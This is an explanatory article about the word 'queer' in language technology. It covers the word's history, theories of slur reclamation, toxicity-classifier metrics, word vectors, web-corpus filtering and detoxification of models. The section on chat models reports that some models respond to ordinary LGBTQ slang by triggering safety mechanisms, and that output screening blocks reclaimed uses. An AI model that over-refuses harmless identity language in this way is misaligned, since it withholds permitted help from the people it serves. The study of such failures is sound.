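# The word "queer" in language technology: slur, self-description, and the problem of telling them apart

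## The word "queer" and the ways it is used

The English adjective and noun "queer" meant "strange" for about three centuries. In the late nineteenth century it became a word for men who had sex with men, then a common insult for gay men and lesbians, and since about 1990 many LGBTQ people have used it as a name for themselves. All of these uses survive, which makes the word difficult for language technology, the software that sorts, screens and writes text. Social media companies and chatbot makers run programs that look for abuse, often with little to go on except the words of a post. Whatever a platform's rules on slurs, someone has to decide whether a particular use of "queer" is a slur, and a program usually makes the first attempt.

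### From "strange" to insult to self-description

In *Barnaby Rudge*, Dickens used "a queer subject" to mean simply an odd man. The word had acquired its sexual sense by 1894, when the Marquess of Queensberry used it that way in a letter later read at Oscar Wilde's trial.

In some places, "queer" was a self-description before it was an insult. The linguist Brontsema (2004), in *A Queer Revolution*, draws on the historian George Chauncey's work on New York in the 1910s and 1920s, where some men called themselves queer. They were mostly middle-class, fairly masculine in manner, and anxious to distance themselves from the more flamboyant men who went by "fairy". Outsiders ignored the distinction and used both words for both groups. By the Second World War, "gay" had largely replaced "queer" in that world, and younger men felt that the older word marked them as abnormal. In England, gay men continued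 to call themselves queer into the 1950s and 1960s.

In 1990, activists used "queer" in a different way, publicly and in response to its use as an insult. Members of ACT UP, an AIDS activist group, founded Queer Nation in New York that year. They chose the most common term of abuse for gay people because it was confrontational. They also wanted an alternative to "gay and lesbian", which they thought left people out and sounded too much like a polite request for acceptance. The group did not use "queer" as a synonym for "gay". At the city's Pride march in June, activists handed out a flyer headed "Queers Read This". Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, describes it as a call to resist homophobic institutions and to join forces under the word "queer".

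In 2004, Brontsema found four concurrent uses of "queer". Some people used it to reject fixed categories of sexuality. Many gay men and lesbians used it because it was shorter than listing every group. On television, it was a fashionable word for gay men, as in *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*. And people still shouted it at strangers as an insult. Brontsema suspects that activists revived the insult for a generation that had nearly forgotten it, since younger bullies had moved on to other words, but this is a conjecture without counts to support it. By 2021, Jusińska described the umbrella sense, which covers anyone who is not heterosexual or not cisgender, as the most common one.

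### Who uses the word, and whom it still hurts

In recent studies, between 5 and 20 per cent of non-heterosexual people identify as queer, as do 21 to 36 per cent of transgender, nonbinary and gender-nonconforming people. Most of the more than 40,000 nonbinary people who answered an international survey in 2025 said they use the word to describe their own gender. So only a minority of LGBTQ people overall call themselves queer, though the word is very common in some groups.

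There are far fewer figures on who finds the word hurtful. Opinion is usually said to divide by age. Brontsema holds that people who were insulted with the word when young oppose its revival, while its supporters are mostly too young to have suffered from it. This is plausible, but Brontsema supports it with quotations from the debate, not a survey.

Edmondson (2022), in *Word norms and measures of linguistic reclamation for LGBTQ+ slurs*, first asked people to list slurs against LGBTQ people. Seventy-four of them named "queer", and only three other words came up more often. In the main study, 155 speakers of British English, 69 of them heterosexual, rated 41 such words from 1 to 5 on how offensive they personally found each word, how negative, how shocking and how taboo, and on how often they used it or heard others use it positively. They also gave the age at which they had learned each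 word.

Edmondson found no significant difference between how offensive respondents over 30 and those aged 16 to 29 rated "queer", which counts against the story that older people find it more offensive. The only rating of "queer" that differed between the groups was the age at which they learned it. The older group had learned it earlier, whereas the younger group had learned every other word with a significant difference of this kind earlier. Edmondson suggests that older people first met "queer" as a harmless word for "odd", a sense that has since faded.

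This does not refute Brontsema's claim. Only ten of the 155 respondents were 60 or older, so the sample included few of the people with the worst memories of the word, and the "over 30" group put a man of 35 together with a man of 75. Edmondson also ran 574 comparisons by age and found 73 significant results. Chance alone would produce about 29 at the usual 5 per cent level, so a single modest difference for a single word is weak evidence. The survey does show that nobody should take the generation gap for granted.

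A finding about the whole list of words is more robust. Wherever heterosexual and non-heterosexual respondents differed on how offensive, negative or taboo a slur was, the heterosexual respondents, whom these words do not target, nearly always gave the harsher rating. This difference matters to anyone who hires strangers to label posts.

LGBTQ people still argue about what to call themselves. The Advocate's *21 words the queer community has and hasn't reclaimed* (2017, updated April 2025) opens with the remark that the question sets off daily fights on social media.

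### Five uses

Five uses of the word need separate names. The example sentences are invented.

- Derogatory use: the speaker says "queer" to insult or demean a person or a group. "Get out of our park, you queers."
- Reclaimed use: a member of the targeted group takes up the insult in defiance, pride or camaraderie. "Yes, I'm the queer your pastor warned you about, and I brought cake."
- Identity use: "queer" is an ordinary name for a person, a community or a field, with no play on the insult. "The queer film society meets on Tuesdays." Here the word is an identity term, a word that names a social group, like "gay" or "Muslim".
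- Mention: the speaker talks about the word or quotes someone who said it, and applies it to nobody. "A man on the bus called my brother a queer."
- The old sense, "odd": "The engine made a queer noise and stopped." It is still common in Irish English.

The distinction between reclaimed use and identity use matters because a program that handles identity use correctly may still fail on reclaimed use, and a test containing only identity use would not detect the failure. The joke about the pastor, a reclaimed use, works only because everyone recognizes the insult in it. It borrows the bigot's word, includes a hostile figure and a taunt, and would mean something else if the pastor said it. The sentence about the film society, an identity use, doesn't depend on an insult or on who says it, and the words around "queer" are neutral.

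Scholars often use "reclamation" for both defiant and neutral uses of a slur by the people it targets. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) counts everything from activism to a neutral name for oneself as reclaimed. In *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels for Lesbian Women* (Klysing, Braun and colleagues, 2024), 276 participants read about a woman or a man who chose one of three kinds of label: "lesbian" or "gay", "queer", or a harsher slur. The study treated "queer" as the reclaimed label, whether or not a particular speaker would mean it defiantly. This broad usage does no harm in a history of a word, but when checking software it hides the cases that are hardest to get right.

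Some uses of "queer" cannot be classified from the words alone. "I'm queer" may be a plain statement on a dating profile or a provocation at a family dinner.

### What makes a slur reclaimable

Philosophers and linguists disagree about how an insult can turn into a name. The disagreement is clearest when the speaker belongs to the out-group, the people whom the slur does not target. An example is a heterosexual man who says of his neighbour, without malice, "She runs the queer book club."

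Brontsema sorts the public debate by whether people think "queer" can be separated from the insult and whether they think anyone should try to reclaim it. Opponents of reclamation answer no to both questions. They think the word will always belong to the people who used it as a weapon, so the man repeats the insult however kindly he means it. Many supporters think the word can be separated from the insult, and they want to make it either neutral or a term of praise. They would count the remark about the book club as a success. Other supporters agree with the opponents that the word will always carry the insult, but they welcome this because "queer" works as a protest only while people can still hear the abuse in it. They would say the man has insulted nobody, but has removed the protest from the word by using it as a synonym for "lesbian".

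Brontsema finds fault with all of them. Meanings change, so no group owns a word permanently. Neutralizing one slur leaves the others in place, and the people who do it are always reacting to someone else's vocabulary. Speakers who use a word in protest cannot control how listeners understand it. For example, Black activists of the late 1960s adopted "Black" to reject everything that "Negro" stood for, but white speakers soon used it as a polite replacement for "Negro".

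In 2014 the philosopher Claudia Bianchi proposed that in-group use works as an echo, an account that Jusińska sets out in detail. A speaker can repeat someone else's thought and show her attitude to it by tone or context. In irony, she rejects it. In Bianchi's example, two gay friends discuss a new colleague, and one says he is sure the man is an f-word. He asserts that the colleague is gay, but he only echoes the contempt, and in doing so mocks it. Bianchi (2024), in *Call me by my name*, adds that such uses help to mark a group's boundaries and give its members a positive identity.

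On this account, outsiders have difficulty using the word ironically because irony succeeds only when the audience can tell that the speaker rejects the thought being echoed. Membership of the insulted group is strong evidence of that rejection. A heterosexual man may reject the thought just as firmly but be unable to make that plain, especially to people who merely overhear him. Bianchi does not think the man with the book club is taking this risk, as he would be if every friendly "queer" were an echo. LGBTQ people allowed academics to use the word, the practice spread, and by now, Bianchi holds, the meaning itself has changed. It seems to follow that an outsider may name the book club but should not greet two friends with "Evening, queers". A moderation program has the same difficulty as someone who overhears the word, because it often has no information about who wrote the sentence.

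Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore took a blunter view in 2013, arguing that slurs are prohibited words and that uttering one offends because it breaks the prohibition, whatever the word means. Quoting a word normally removes its expressive force, so a person who writes that "ouch" has four letters expresses no pain. Slurs still offend inside quotation marks, which a prohibition on the word itself explains better than theories of meaning do. If "queer" is a prohibited word, then the man breaks the prohibition when he mentions the book club, and so does a reporter who quotes a bully. Yet broadcasters and universities put the word in titles. A defender of the theory has to say that the prohibition has lapsed, at least in such settings, and then explain how prohibitions lapse.

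Lepore no longer thinks that prohibition is enough to explain why slurs offend. Stojnić and Lepore describe a class on filler words in which the instructor announced that he would say the Mandarin word for "that", which sounds like the n-word. It caused outrage, although nobody was confused about which word it was. The instructor had not broken a ban on slurs, because he had not uttered one. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that the offensiveness attaches to a word's "articulation", its sound or spelling, rather than to its meaning or the word itself. They describe this offensiveness as a loose cluster of bad associations that differ between people, places and periods.

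Applied to "queer", this account predicts that the remark about the book club will hurt a listener whom the sound of the word reminds of the school playground, while the listener next to him will not notice it. This fits the quarrels over the word well, but the account is hard to test because associations can vary without limit, so it would fit almost any other pattern of reactions too. One of its supporting cases, the n-word, has an in-group form with its own pronunciation and spelling. "Queer" is spelled the same way in the threat in the park, the joke about the pastor and the film society example, so a program cannot tell these uses apart by spelling.

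*Pride and Prejudiced* (Jeshion, 2020) answers the question about outsiders most directly, arguing that slurs are reclaimed in two ways. In pride reclamation, members of the group use the slur while openly showing pride in belonging, and present it to the world as a fitting name for themselves. Jeshion's main example is "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the slur only among themselves, to express camaraderie under oppression, as with the n-word. On this account, a group that publicly adopts a word as its name tacitly permits others to use it, so the man may speak of the queer book club as freely as his neighbour does. He would not have that permission if the word had gone through insular reclamation. Researchers have since used these categories to label posts.

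A number of philosophers would explain this as ambiguity. Ritchie's *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs* cites several who hold that a slur gains a further meaning when its targets reclaim it. One of them, Christopher Potts, contrasts "queer" as used by lesbian and gay activists with "queer" on conservative talk radio. But ambiguity alone cannot fully explain reclaimed slurs. Anyone may use either sense of "bank", so if slurs were merely ambiguous, outsiders could use the friendly sense of every reclaimed one.

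Jusińska argues that Bianchi and Jeshion describe different stages of reclamation. This answers Jeshion's objection that an ironic echo leaves the insulting meaning unchanged, and so cannot explain how a word becomes harmless. On Jusińska's account, people in the group first echo the insult in order to reject it. Then they begin to identify with that act of defiance, which creates a new meaning. Others in the group imitate them. Eventually outsiders notice, and they may adopt the new meaning, leave it alone or make it tamer. In the end, the old and new meanings coexist, or one replaces the other. Jusińska also makes a fair factual objection to Jeshion's description of pride reclamation as direct and sincere, with mockery of bigots optional. The people who handed out "Queers Read This" were furious, and they needed readers to still hear the insult in the word.

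The public record supports Jeshion's prediction about "queer", but only for identity use. Outsiders write "queer cinema" and "queer studies" without being taken for bigots. Reclaimed use is still much as Bianchi describes it, and a heterosexual stranger who used the line about the pastor would puzzle or offend most listeners. Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which use each theory is about.

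### Measuring a program's mistakes

A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how abusive it is likely to be. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores at or above it. The table shows how an imaginary classifier handles 100 invented posts, all containing "queer", at two thresholds. Only the derogatory posts count as harmful.

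| Use of "queer" | Posts | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Reclaimed | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Identity | 40 | 8 | 1 |
| Mention | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| "Odd" | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 12 |

A false positive is a harmless text that the system flags as harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the system produces 25 false positives: 12 reclaimed posts, 8 identity posts and 5 mentions. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 15 out of 40, or 0.38. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the system flags, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Raising one usually lowers the other. At a threshold of 0.8, precision rises to 8 out of 12, or 0.67, while recall falls to 8 out of 20, or 0.40.

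Researchers like to have a single number, and the common choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a system cannot earn a good F1 by doing well on only one of them. In the table, F1 is 0.50 at both thresholds, but the lower one flags 25 harmless posts and misses 5 insults, while the higher one flags 4 harmless posts and misses 12 insults. The people affected would not consider these results equally good. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the labels. The "harmless" label has an F1 of 0.79 at the lower threshold, so macro-F1 there is 0.64.

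Totals also don't show differences between uses. At the lower threshold, the classifier flags 60 per cent of the reclaimed posts and 20 per cent of the identity posts. A test on identity posts alone would miss the higher rate for reclaimed posts.

All of these measures take it for granted that somebody knows which posts are harmful. In practice human annotators decide, and they disagree. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would give. Suppose that one annotator marks the 20 derogatory posts as harmful, and that another marks the 40 posts that the classifier flagged at 0.5. They agree on 15 harmful posts and 55 harmless ones, so on 70 out of 100. That sounds respectable, but both of them call most posts harmless, and two people who did so at random would often agree too. Alpha corrects for this:

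alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 0.30. The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all 200 differ. With 60 "harmful" and 140 "harmless" answers, that chance is about 0.42. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.42, or about 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A low alpha may come from careless work or from annotators understanding the word differently, and alpha does not distinguish between the two.

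## How language models learn the word's meanings

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Whatever it has learned about the five uses of "queer" comes from the words that surround each use in that text. In old novels "queer" describes noises and feelings, on event pages it describes film societies, and in some forums it appears in threats. How well the model can separate the uses depends on how it stores this information and on which texts its makers chose.

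### One vector for every use

A model represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that act as coordinates. Word2vec, a method that Google researchers published in 2013, starts with a random vector for each spelling. It runs through the text, uses each word's vector to guess the words nearby, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each guess to improve the next one. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

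The drawback is that each spelling gets only one vector. Imagine a map with just two dimensions. The first number stands for how much abusive language surrounds a word, the second for how much talk of community life does. Suppose that derogatory use alone would give "queer" the vector (0.9, 0.1) and identity use alone would give it (0.1, 0.9). The cosine similarity of these two is only 0.22. If 40 per cent of the occurrences are derogatory and 60 per cent are identity use, the single vector comes out at roughly the weighted average:

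0.4 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.42, 0.58)

This average has a similarity of 0.87 to identity use and 0.67 to derogatory use. A program that uses this vector for the word in the film society's notice places it much closer to derogatory use than the notice warrants (0.67 instead of 0.22), because the average includes other people's uses of the word.

Researchers who use such vectors sometimes avoid the problem by dropping the word. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, studied how the New York Times wrote about LGBTQ people between 1986 and 2015. They left "queer" out of their list of labels because its other senses were more frequent in the earlier years. They left "mouse" and "flea" out of their vector for vermin for much the same reason.

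### A new vector in each sentence

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, treats the stored vector as a starting point only. A transformer has many layers, and each of them updates the vector of every word with information from other words in the text. The central step is called attention. To update "queer", the layer first computes a score for each word in the sentence, which reflects how relevant that word is to "queer". It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Then it multiplies each word's contribution, a vector called its value, by its weight, and adds the total to the old vector:

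new vector = old vector + sum of (weight × value)

The numbers in this example are invented, but a real layer does the same arithmetic. With the same two dimensions as before, "queer" starts at (0.42, 0.58) in both "I'm a proud queer woman" and "get out, you queer". In the first sentence, the layer gives "proud" and "woman" a weight of 0.4 each and "queer" a weight of 0.2. The values are (0, 0.9) for "proud", (0.1, 0.6) for "woman" and (0.42, 0.58) for "queer". In the second sentence, "out" and "you" get the 0.4 weights instead, and their values are (0.9, 0) and (0.6, 0.1).

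| | "I'm a proud queer woman" | "get out, you queer" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector of "queer" | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| Words with the most weight | "proud", "woman" | "out", "you" |
| Attention adds | (0.12, 0.72) | (0.68, 0.16) |
| Vector after one layer | (0.54, 1.30) | (1.10, 0.74) |

After one layer, the first vector already leans towards community life and the second towards abuse. Later layers work with vectors that earlier layers have changed, so by then the vector of "you" may also reflect the order to leave. Grammar also helps, because "queer" is an adjective in the first sentence and a noun the speaker uses to insult someone in the second. The uses are regions of the map rather than entries in a list that the model picks from, and some sentences fall between them.

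The calculation for the first sentence applies to models such as BERT (2018), which use the words on both sides of a word to compute its vector. Most chat models work from left to right, so their vector for "queer" can reflect "proud" but not "woman". This loses little information, because the vector for "woman" can reflect "queer", and the model uses both vectors when it answers.

Contextual vectors avoid averaging all of a word's uses together, but they cannot reflect information that is missing from the text. The joke about the pastor's warning gets the same vectors whether a lesbian or the pastor posts it, unless the model also receives information about the author.

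### How the word shifted over the decades

Single vectors are still useful to historians of language, who can train them on texts from one period at a time and compare them to see how a word's meaning changes. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, used this method on six historical corpora in four languages, covering two centuries. They found that frequent words change more slowly, and that words with many senses change faster than others of the same frequency. Since "queer" is relatively infrequent and has many senses, one would expect its meaning to change.

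The field's usual example of a word changing meaning, however, is "gay", which Mendelsohn and colleagues cite. Its vector was near "cheerful" and "dapper" in the early twentieth century, and by the 1970s it reflected the word's present meaning. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 86 papers on LGBTQ people and language technology, had to exclude papers that mentioned "gay" only to illustrate language change.

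"Queer" appears incidentally in the New York Times study. Mendelsohn and colleagues trained vectors on all the articles and then trained them further on each year separately. In 1986, "queer" was among the ten words nearest to "gay", along with "homophobia", "feminist" and "vigilante", but it is not on the lists for 2000 or 2015. Lists of ten are weak evidence, especially for uncommon words. The study's main comparison, between "gay" and "homosexual", is stronger evidence, and it shows that vectors reflect attitudes as well as what words refer to. By 2015 "gay" was near "marriage" and "equality", while "homosexual", which refers to the same people, was near "bestiality" and "pedophilia".

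The best numbers for "queer" itself come from Rosenow (2025), *Queer strange, or queer gay?*, which searched the scripts of American and Canadian television shows for "queer" and words that begin with it, and sorted more than 800 hits by hand. None of the hits from the 1950s to the 1970s referred to LGBTQ people. The first that did came from the 1980s. The rate peaked at 4.88 per million words in the 2000s and fell in the 2010s. "Gay" and its derivatives reached 82.20 per million in the 2000s, so "queer" was never a common word on television.

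Over the whole period, 78 per cent of the hits had the LGBTQ sense. In another 9 per cent, Rosenow could not tell from the surrounding lines which sense the writers meant, compared with 1 per cent for "gay". One hit that Rosenow could classify shows the difficulty. A character says, "I'm feeling a bit queer", and gets the reply, "Don't ask. Don't tell." The reply alludes to the American military's former policy on gay service members and turns a remark about nausea into a joke about sexuality. A model that processes text from left to right computes its vector for "queer" before it reaches the reply.

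Rosenow's figure of 78 per cent includes both insults and self-descriptions, so it shows whom the word referred to but not how the speaker meant it. It is also based on only about 650 lines of dialogue, so a handful of scripts could shift the rate for a decade. (A single episode of *South Park* contributed 19 instances of "gay fish" to the count for "gay".) Television writers also had to satisfy network censors. Usage on social media may have changed differently. Weber and colleagues cite studies of anti-LGBTQ posts on Twitter, in English and in Mexican Spanish, in which many derogatory words declined over time while the vocabulary for LGBTQ people grew.

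### What the web filters removed

A model trains on text from all these decades at once, in whatever proportions its training data contains them. For models trained on web pages, most of that text is recent. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages that Google built from an April 2019 crawl and used to train its T5 model. It estimated that 92 per cent of the pages dated from the preceding decade, based on when the Internet Archive had first recorded a sample of them. A model trained on C4 therefore learned "queer" largely from people who wrote after 2010, when identity use was well established.

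The makers of C4 also deleted every page that contained any word on *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. Shutterstock used the list to keep its search box from suggesting embarrassing things, and its test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions but much too broad for choosing a language model's training text, because the list includes words such as "sex" and one occurrence was enough to remove a whole page.

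Dodge and colleagues report that the list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text. The deleted pages were over three times as long as those that remained, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31 per cent belonged to groups of largely sexual pages. Others dealt with medicine, law, religion or the care of infants.

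To see whom this affected, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns that name social groups, such as "gays" or "Muslims". For each they computed the pointwise mutual information between the mention and the deletion:

PMI = log [ P(mention and deletion) / (P(mention) × P(deletion)) ]

The result is zero if pages that mention the group are deleted at the ordinary rate, and positive if they are deleted more often. Words for sexual orientations had the highest values, above those for races and ethnic groups. The researchers then read 50 of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, and were probably deleted because "same-sex" contains a word on the filter's list. Most of the pages they read were what the filter was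 meant to catch, but a filter that also removes discussion of marriage law leaves a model with less of the ordinary text in which LGBTQ people appear.

Whether "queer" was on the list is unconfirmed. Dodge and colleagues quote a few entries, including the f-word, but not "queer", and none of their 22 search patterns includes it. Shutterstock invited the public to add words, so "queer" could also have been in some versions of the list and not others. C4 excluded every page that used "queer" if the word was listed, and otherwise still excluded those where it appeared alongside "sex" or another listed word.

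In the second case, the filter would have removed some of the five uses more than others. A university's page about queer studies may well contain no listed word, while reclaimed and derogatory uses often come with swearing, other slurs and frank talk about sex. Such a filter probably leaves identity use over-represented and gives the model fewer examples of reclaimed and derogatory use, the two that are hardest to tell apart, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

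The filter also removed some dialects more than others. It deleted 42 per cent of the pages that a program, guessing dialect from word choice, labelled as African American English, compared with 6 per cent of those labelled as the English associated with white Americans. LGBTQ slang borrows heavily from African American English, so the filter will have deleted some of that slang too.

C4 is an old corpus, and Dodge and colleagues advised against using such lists, but the problem has persisted. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they found there. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination less represented in the remaining text.

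### Training models away from toxic text

Filtering changes the text before training. Developers can also steer a trained model away from abusive language, which researchers call detoxification. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested how detoxification affected GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Researchers have compared several methods for making a language model's output less toxic. DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments, which is meant to make toxic output less likely. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal vectors as it generates text. GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a second, smaller model trained on harmless text.

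The test measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 129 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 129 equally likely words. Detoxification should raise perplexity on toxic tweets without changing it on harmless ones. Xu and colleagues collected 1,000 harmless tweets containing at least one of 26 words for minorities, including "queer", and compared them with tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

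| Tweets | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, white-associated English | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Harmless, white-associated English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Harmless, naming a minority | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

With PPLM, perplexity roughly doubled on ordinary harmless tweets but rose more than fourfold on harmless tweets that named a minority. All three methods were meant to make the model worse at producing abuse, yet they raised perplexity by a slightly larger factor on harmless tweets about minorities, such as gay or Muslim people, than on toxic tweets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments used for all the methods, in which text that names minorities was labelled "toxic" disproportionately often.

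It is less clear how much of this applies to "queer". The study gives no separate figure for any of the 26 words. It used Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, to select the harmless tweets, and such a classifier may well have excluded reclaimed uses before the test began. People judged the model's writing only on prompts in the two dialects, not on prompts that named minorities. The perplexity result is good evidence that detoxification could damage a model's handling of identity use, but little evidence about reclaimed use.

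### What chat models do with the word

The makers of current chat models rely mostly on other methods, training the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. The figures for GPT-2 therefore do not apply to these models, and recent studies give only incomplete evidence about them.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) used a test called SLANG-Q to ask Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 and two Llama models to define LGBTQ terms. They listed 118 terms, with "queer" filed under "reclaimed", and searched for them in 185,795 entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Of 3,184 matching sentences, 58 per cent used the term in an unrelated sense, as with "bear" or "tea". Each model had to define terms with or without an example sentence, and the prompt addressed it as either a language expert or an expert in "queer internet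 slang".

SLANG-Q separates what a model offers unprompted from what it can work out from a sentence or a hint. Denitto and Savoldi threw out 327 sentences as harmful or vulgar, along with cases where they could not tell whether the use was friendly, since Urban Dictionary gives no reliable information about authors. These exclusions are reasonable for a collection of community slang, but they mean that a model could get a perfect score on SLANG-Q without being able to tell a friendly "queer" from a hostile one.

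When models write about LGBTQ people, they seem to use the word readily, but in a narrow range of settings. *Unequal Voices* (2025) compares texts that Llama 3.3 70B wrote about LGBTQ people with texts it wrote about others, and lists the words that best distinguish them. In descriptions of a person, "queer" is one of the ten most distinctive words, along with "pronouns", "workplaces", "advocacy" and "inclusivity". In medical texts, the words for LGBTQ people include "hormone" and "transition", while those for one of the comparison groups include "cardiovascular" and "cough". The lists show which words differ between the groups, not how often each occurs. Still, this is "queer" as a staff diversity policy would use it, as an official term for an identity. One would expect this from a model whose training favoured respectable text, although the lists cannot show whether filtering, later training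 or the prompts caused it.

Models also react to how users word their messages. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several other models with LGBTQ slang and with language that assumes heterosexuality, then compared the emotional content of the replies. Replies to the slang contained more negative emotion. Language that assumes heterosexuality could trigger the models' safety mechanisms, so slurs are not the only trigger. The emotion measure is ambiguous because a reply that sympathizes with someone about discrimination may also score as negative. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

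Refusal is the least documented behaviour, and there seem to be no published figures on how often a current chat model declines to repeat, explain or use "queer" in particular. A chatbot's replies are also poor evidence of what its model has learned, because many companies screen replies before users see them. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) argues that scoring a chatbot's language for toxicity blocks reclaimed use. If the scorer treats the line about the pastor as abuse, the user never sees it, even if the model could have explained the joke.

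## The view that the word should be flagged, and what false alarms cost

The most cautious way to moderate "queer" is to have a program flag every post that contains the word, and then have a person or another program decide what happens to the post. There is a case for this policy, even though it makes no distinction between a film society and a threat in a park.

### The case for a warning sign

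Strangers still use the word to attack people, sometimes in ways that a program would otherwise miss. "Get out of our park, you queers" contains no swearing and no threat of violence, so a simple filter that ignores "queer" would have little else to flag.

Word lists also take almost no computing power, since the program only splits a post into words and looks each one up. *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community's freedom of expression* (Sulmicelli, 2023) fairly ranks such filters below machine learning because they ignore context. But when a list flags a post wrongly, anyone who can read the list can see why, and an editor can delete the entry the same day. A classifier can't be corrected this way, because its score is computed from millions of learned numbers and nobody can pick out and delete the one responsible for "queer".

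A flag also doesn't have to remove a post. Sulmicelli describes hybrid systems, in which an algorithm picks out suspicious posts and a human moderator decides whether they stay. In the earlier example of 100 invented posts containing "queer", 20 of them derogatory, a word list flags all 100, so its recall is 1 but its precision is only 0.20. The imaginary classifier missed five insults even at its lower threshold. If a competent person reads every flagged post before anything happens to it, the 80 false alarms take some time to read, but no harmless post is removed.

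How worthwhile this is depends on how often people use the word as an insult. If only 2 posts in 100 were derogatory, moderators would read 49 harmless posts for every insult they found. People who do that all day get careless, and their employer eventually considers having a program do it instead.

LGBTQ people do not necessarily want lighter moderation. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares how different groups judged identical online comments. After adjustment for age, education and politics, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents had a 0.33 probability of asking for a comment to be removed, against 0.31 for everyone else. The gap is small, and it concerns comments in general. Someone may well want more abuse removed and still want "queer" left alone.

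Slurs can also drive people out of a conversation. In *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about posts, ruled that Meta was wrong to remove a harmless post. But the Board accepted that slurs with no contextual clues can "intimidate, upset or offend users in ways that inhibit online expression". On this argument, leaving the word up limits free speech too.

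### Overhearing a reclaimed slur

The most direct experimental evidence for caution is *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), a study from Poland by the psychologists Dominik Puchała, Michał Bilewicz and Aleksandra Świderska. It tested how people are affected when they overhear gay people using a slur among themselves.

*Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told 489 heterosexual adults that they were evaluating software for cleaning up recordings of crowded places. Some participants heard neutral remarks about gay people, and the others heard clips containing an anti-gay slur. The researchers told half of those who heard the slur that the recording came from a pride parade, and the other half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then listened to new recordings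 of ordinary anti-gay hate speech, rated how offensive it was, and answered questions about their acceptance of gay people.

Conservatives and moderates who believed they had heard a pride parade rated the later hate speech as less offensive than those who had heard the neutral remarks. They were also less accepting of gay people afterwards, for example as neighbours or family members. The effect was not significant among liberals. A second experiment, with 242 conservatives, gave the same result.

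The third experiment had 181 gay participants. Their mood fell by about the same amount after they heard the slur whether or not they thought it came from a pride parade, and the friendlier setting did not reduce the effect of the hate speech that followed. Software that analysed their facial expressions measured similar levels of negative emotion in both cases. But the clips did not increase internalized homophobia or reduce the participants' sense of their own power.

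This is evidence against the idea that reclamation makes a slur harmless to everyone who hears it. It is much weaker evidence for flagging "queer". The experiments used a different slur, and Petrova's own example of an insult that many people now use neutrally or proudly is "queer". The two versions apparently differed only in how the researchers described the setting, so listeners heard a slur with a description attached, not someone joking at a bigot's expense. The experiments covered reclaimed use but not identity use, and nobody heard anything like the film society's notice.

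Acting on the first two experiments would also be morally troubling, because a platform would silence a gay man for what a conservative who overhears him may come to think. The third experiment gives a better reason to act, since the people hurt are gay themselves. But a filter that each user could switch on would protect them without stopping anyone else from using the word.

### Meta's lists and rules

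Meta keeps a separate slur list for each "market", meaning a region or community, because a word can be an insult in one country and ordinary in another. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional staff study how people use a word locally and collect at least 50 posts that contain it. Policy staff then check the findings against the company's rules. Once a year, the teams review whether each word on the lists is still offensive enough to stay.

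Fifty posts is a small sample for a word with several uses. If one post in 25 is a reclaimed use, a random sample of 50 will contain two on average, and about 13 per cent of such samples will contain none. Staff may still notice the reclaimed use, since they also consult news articles and academic studies.

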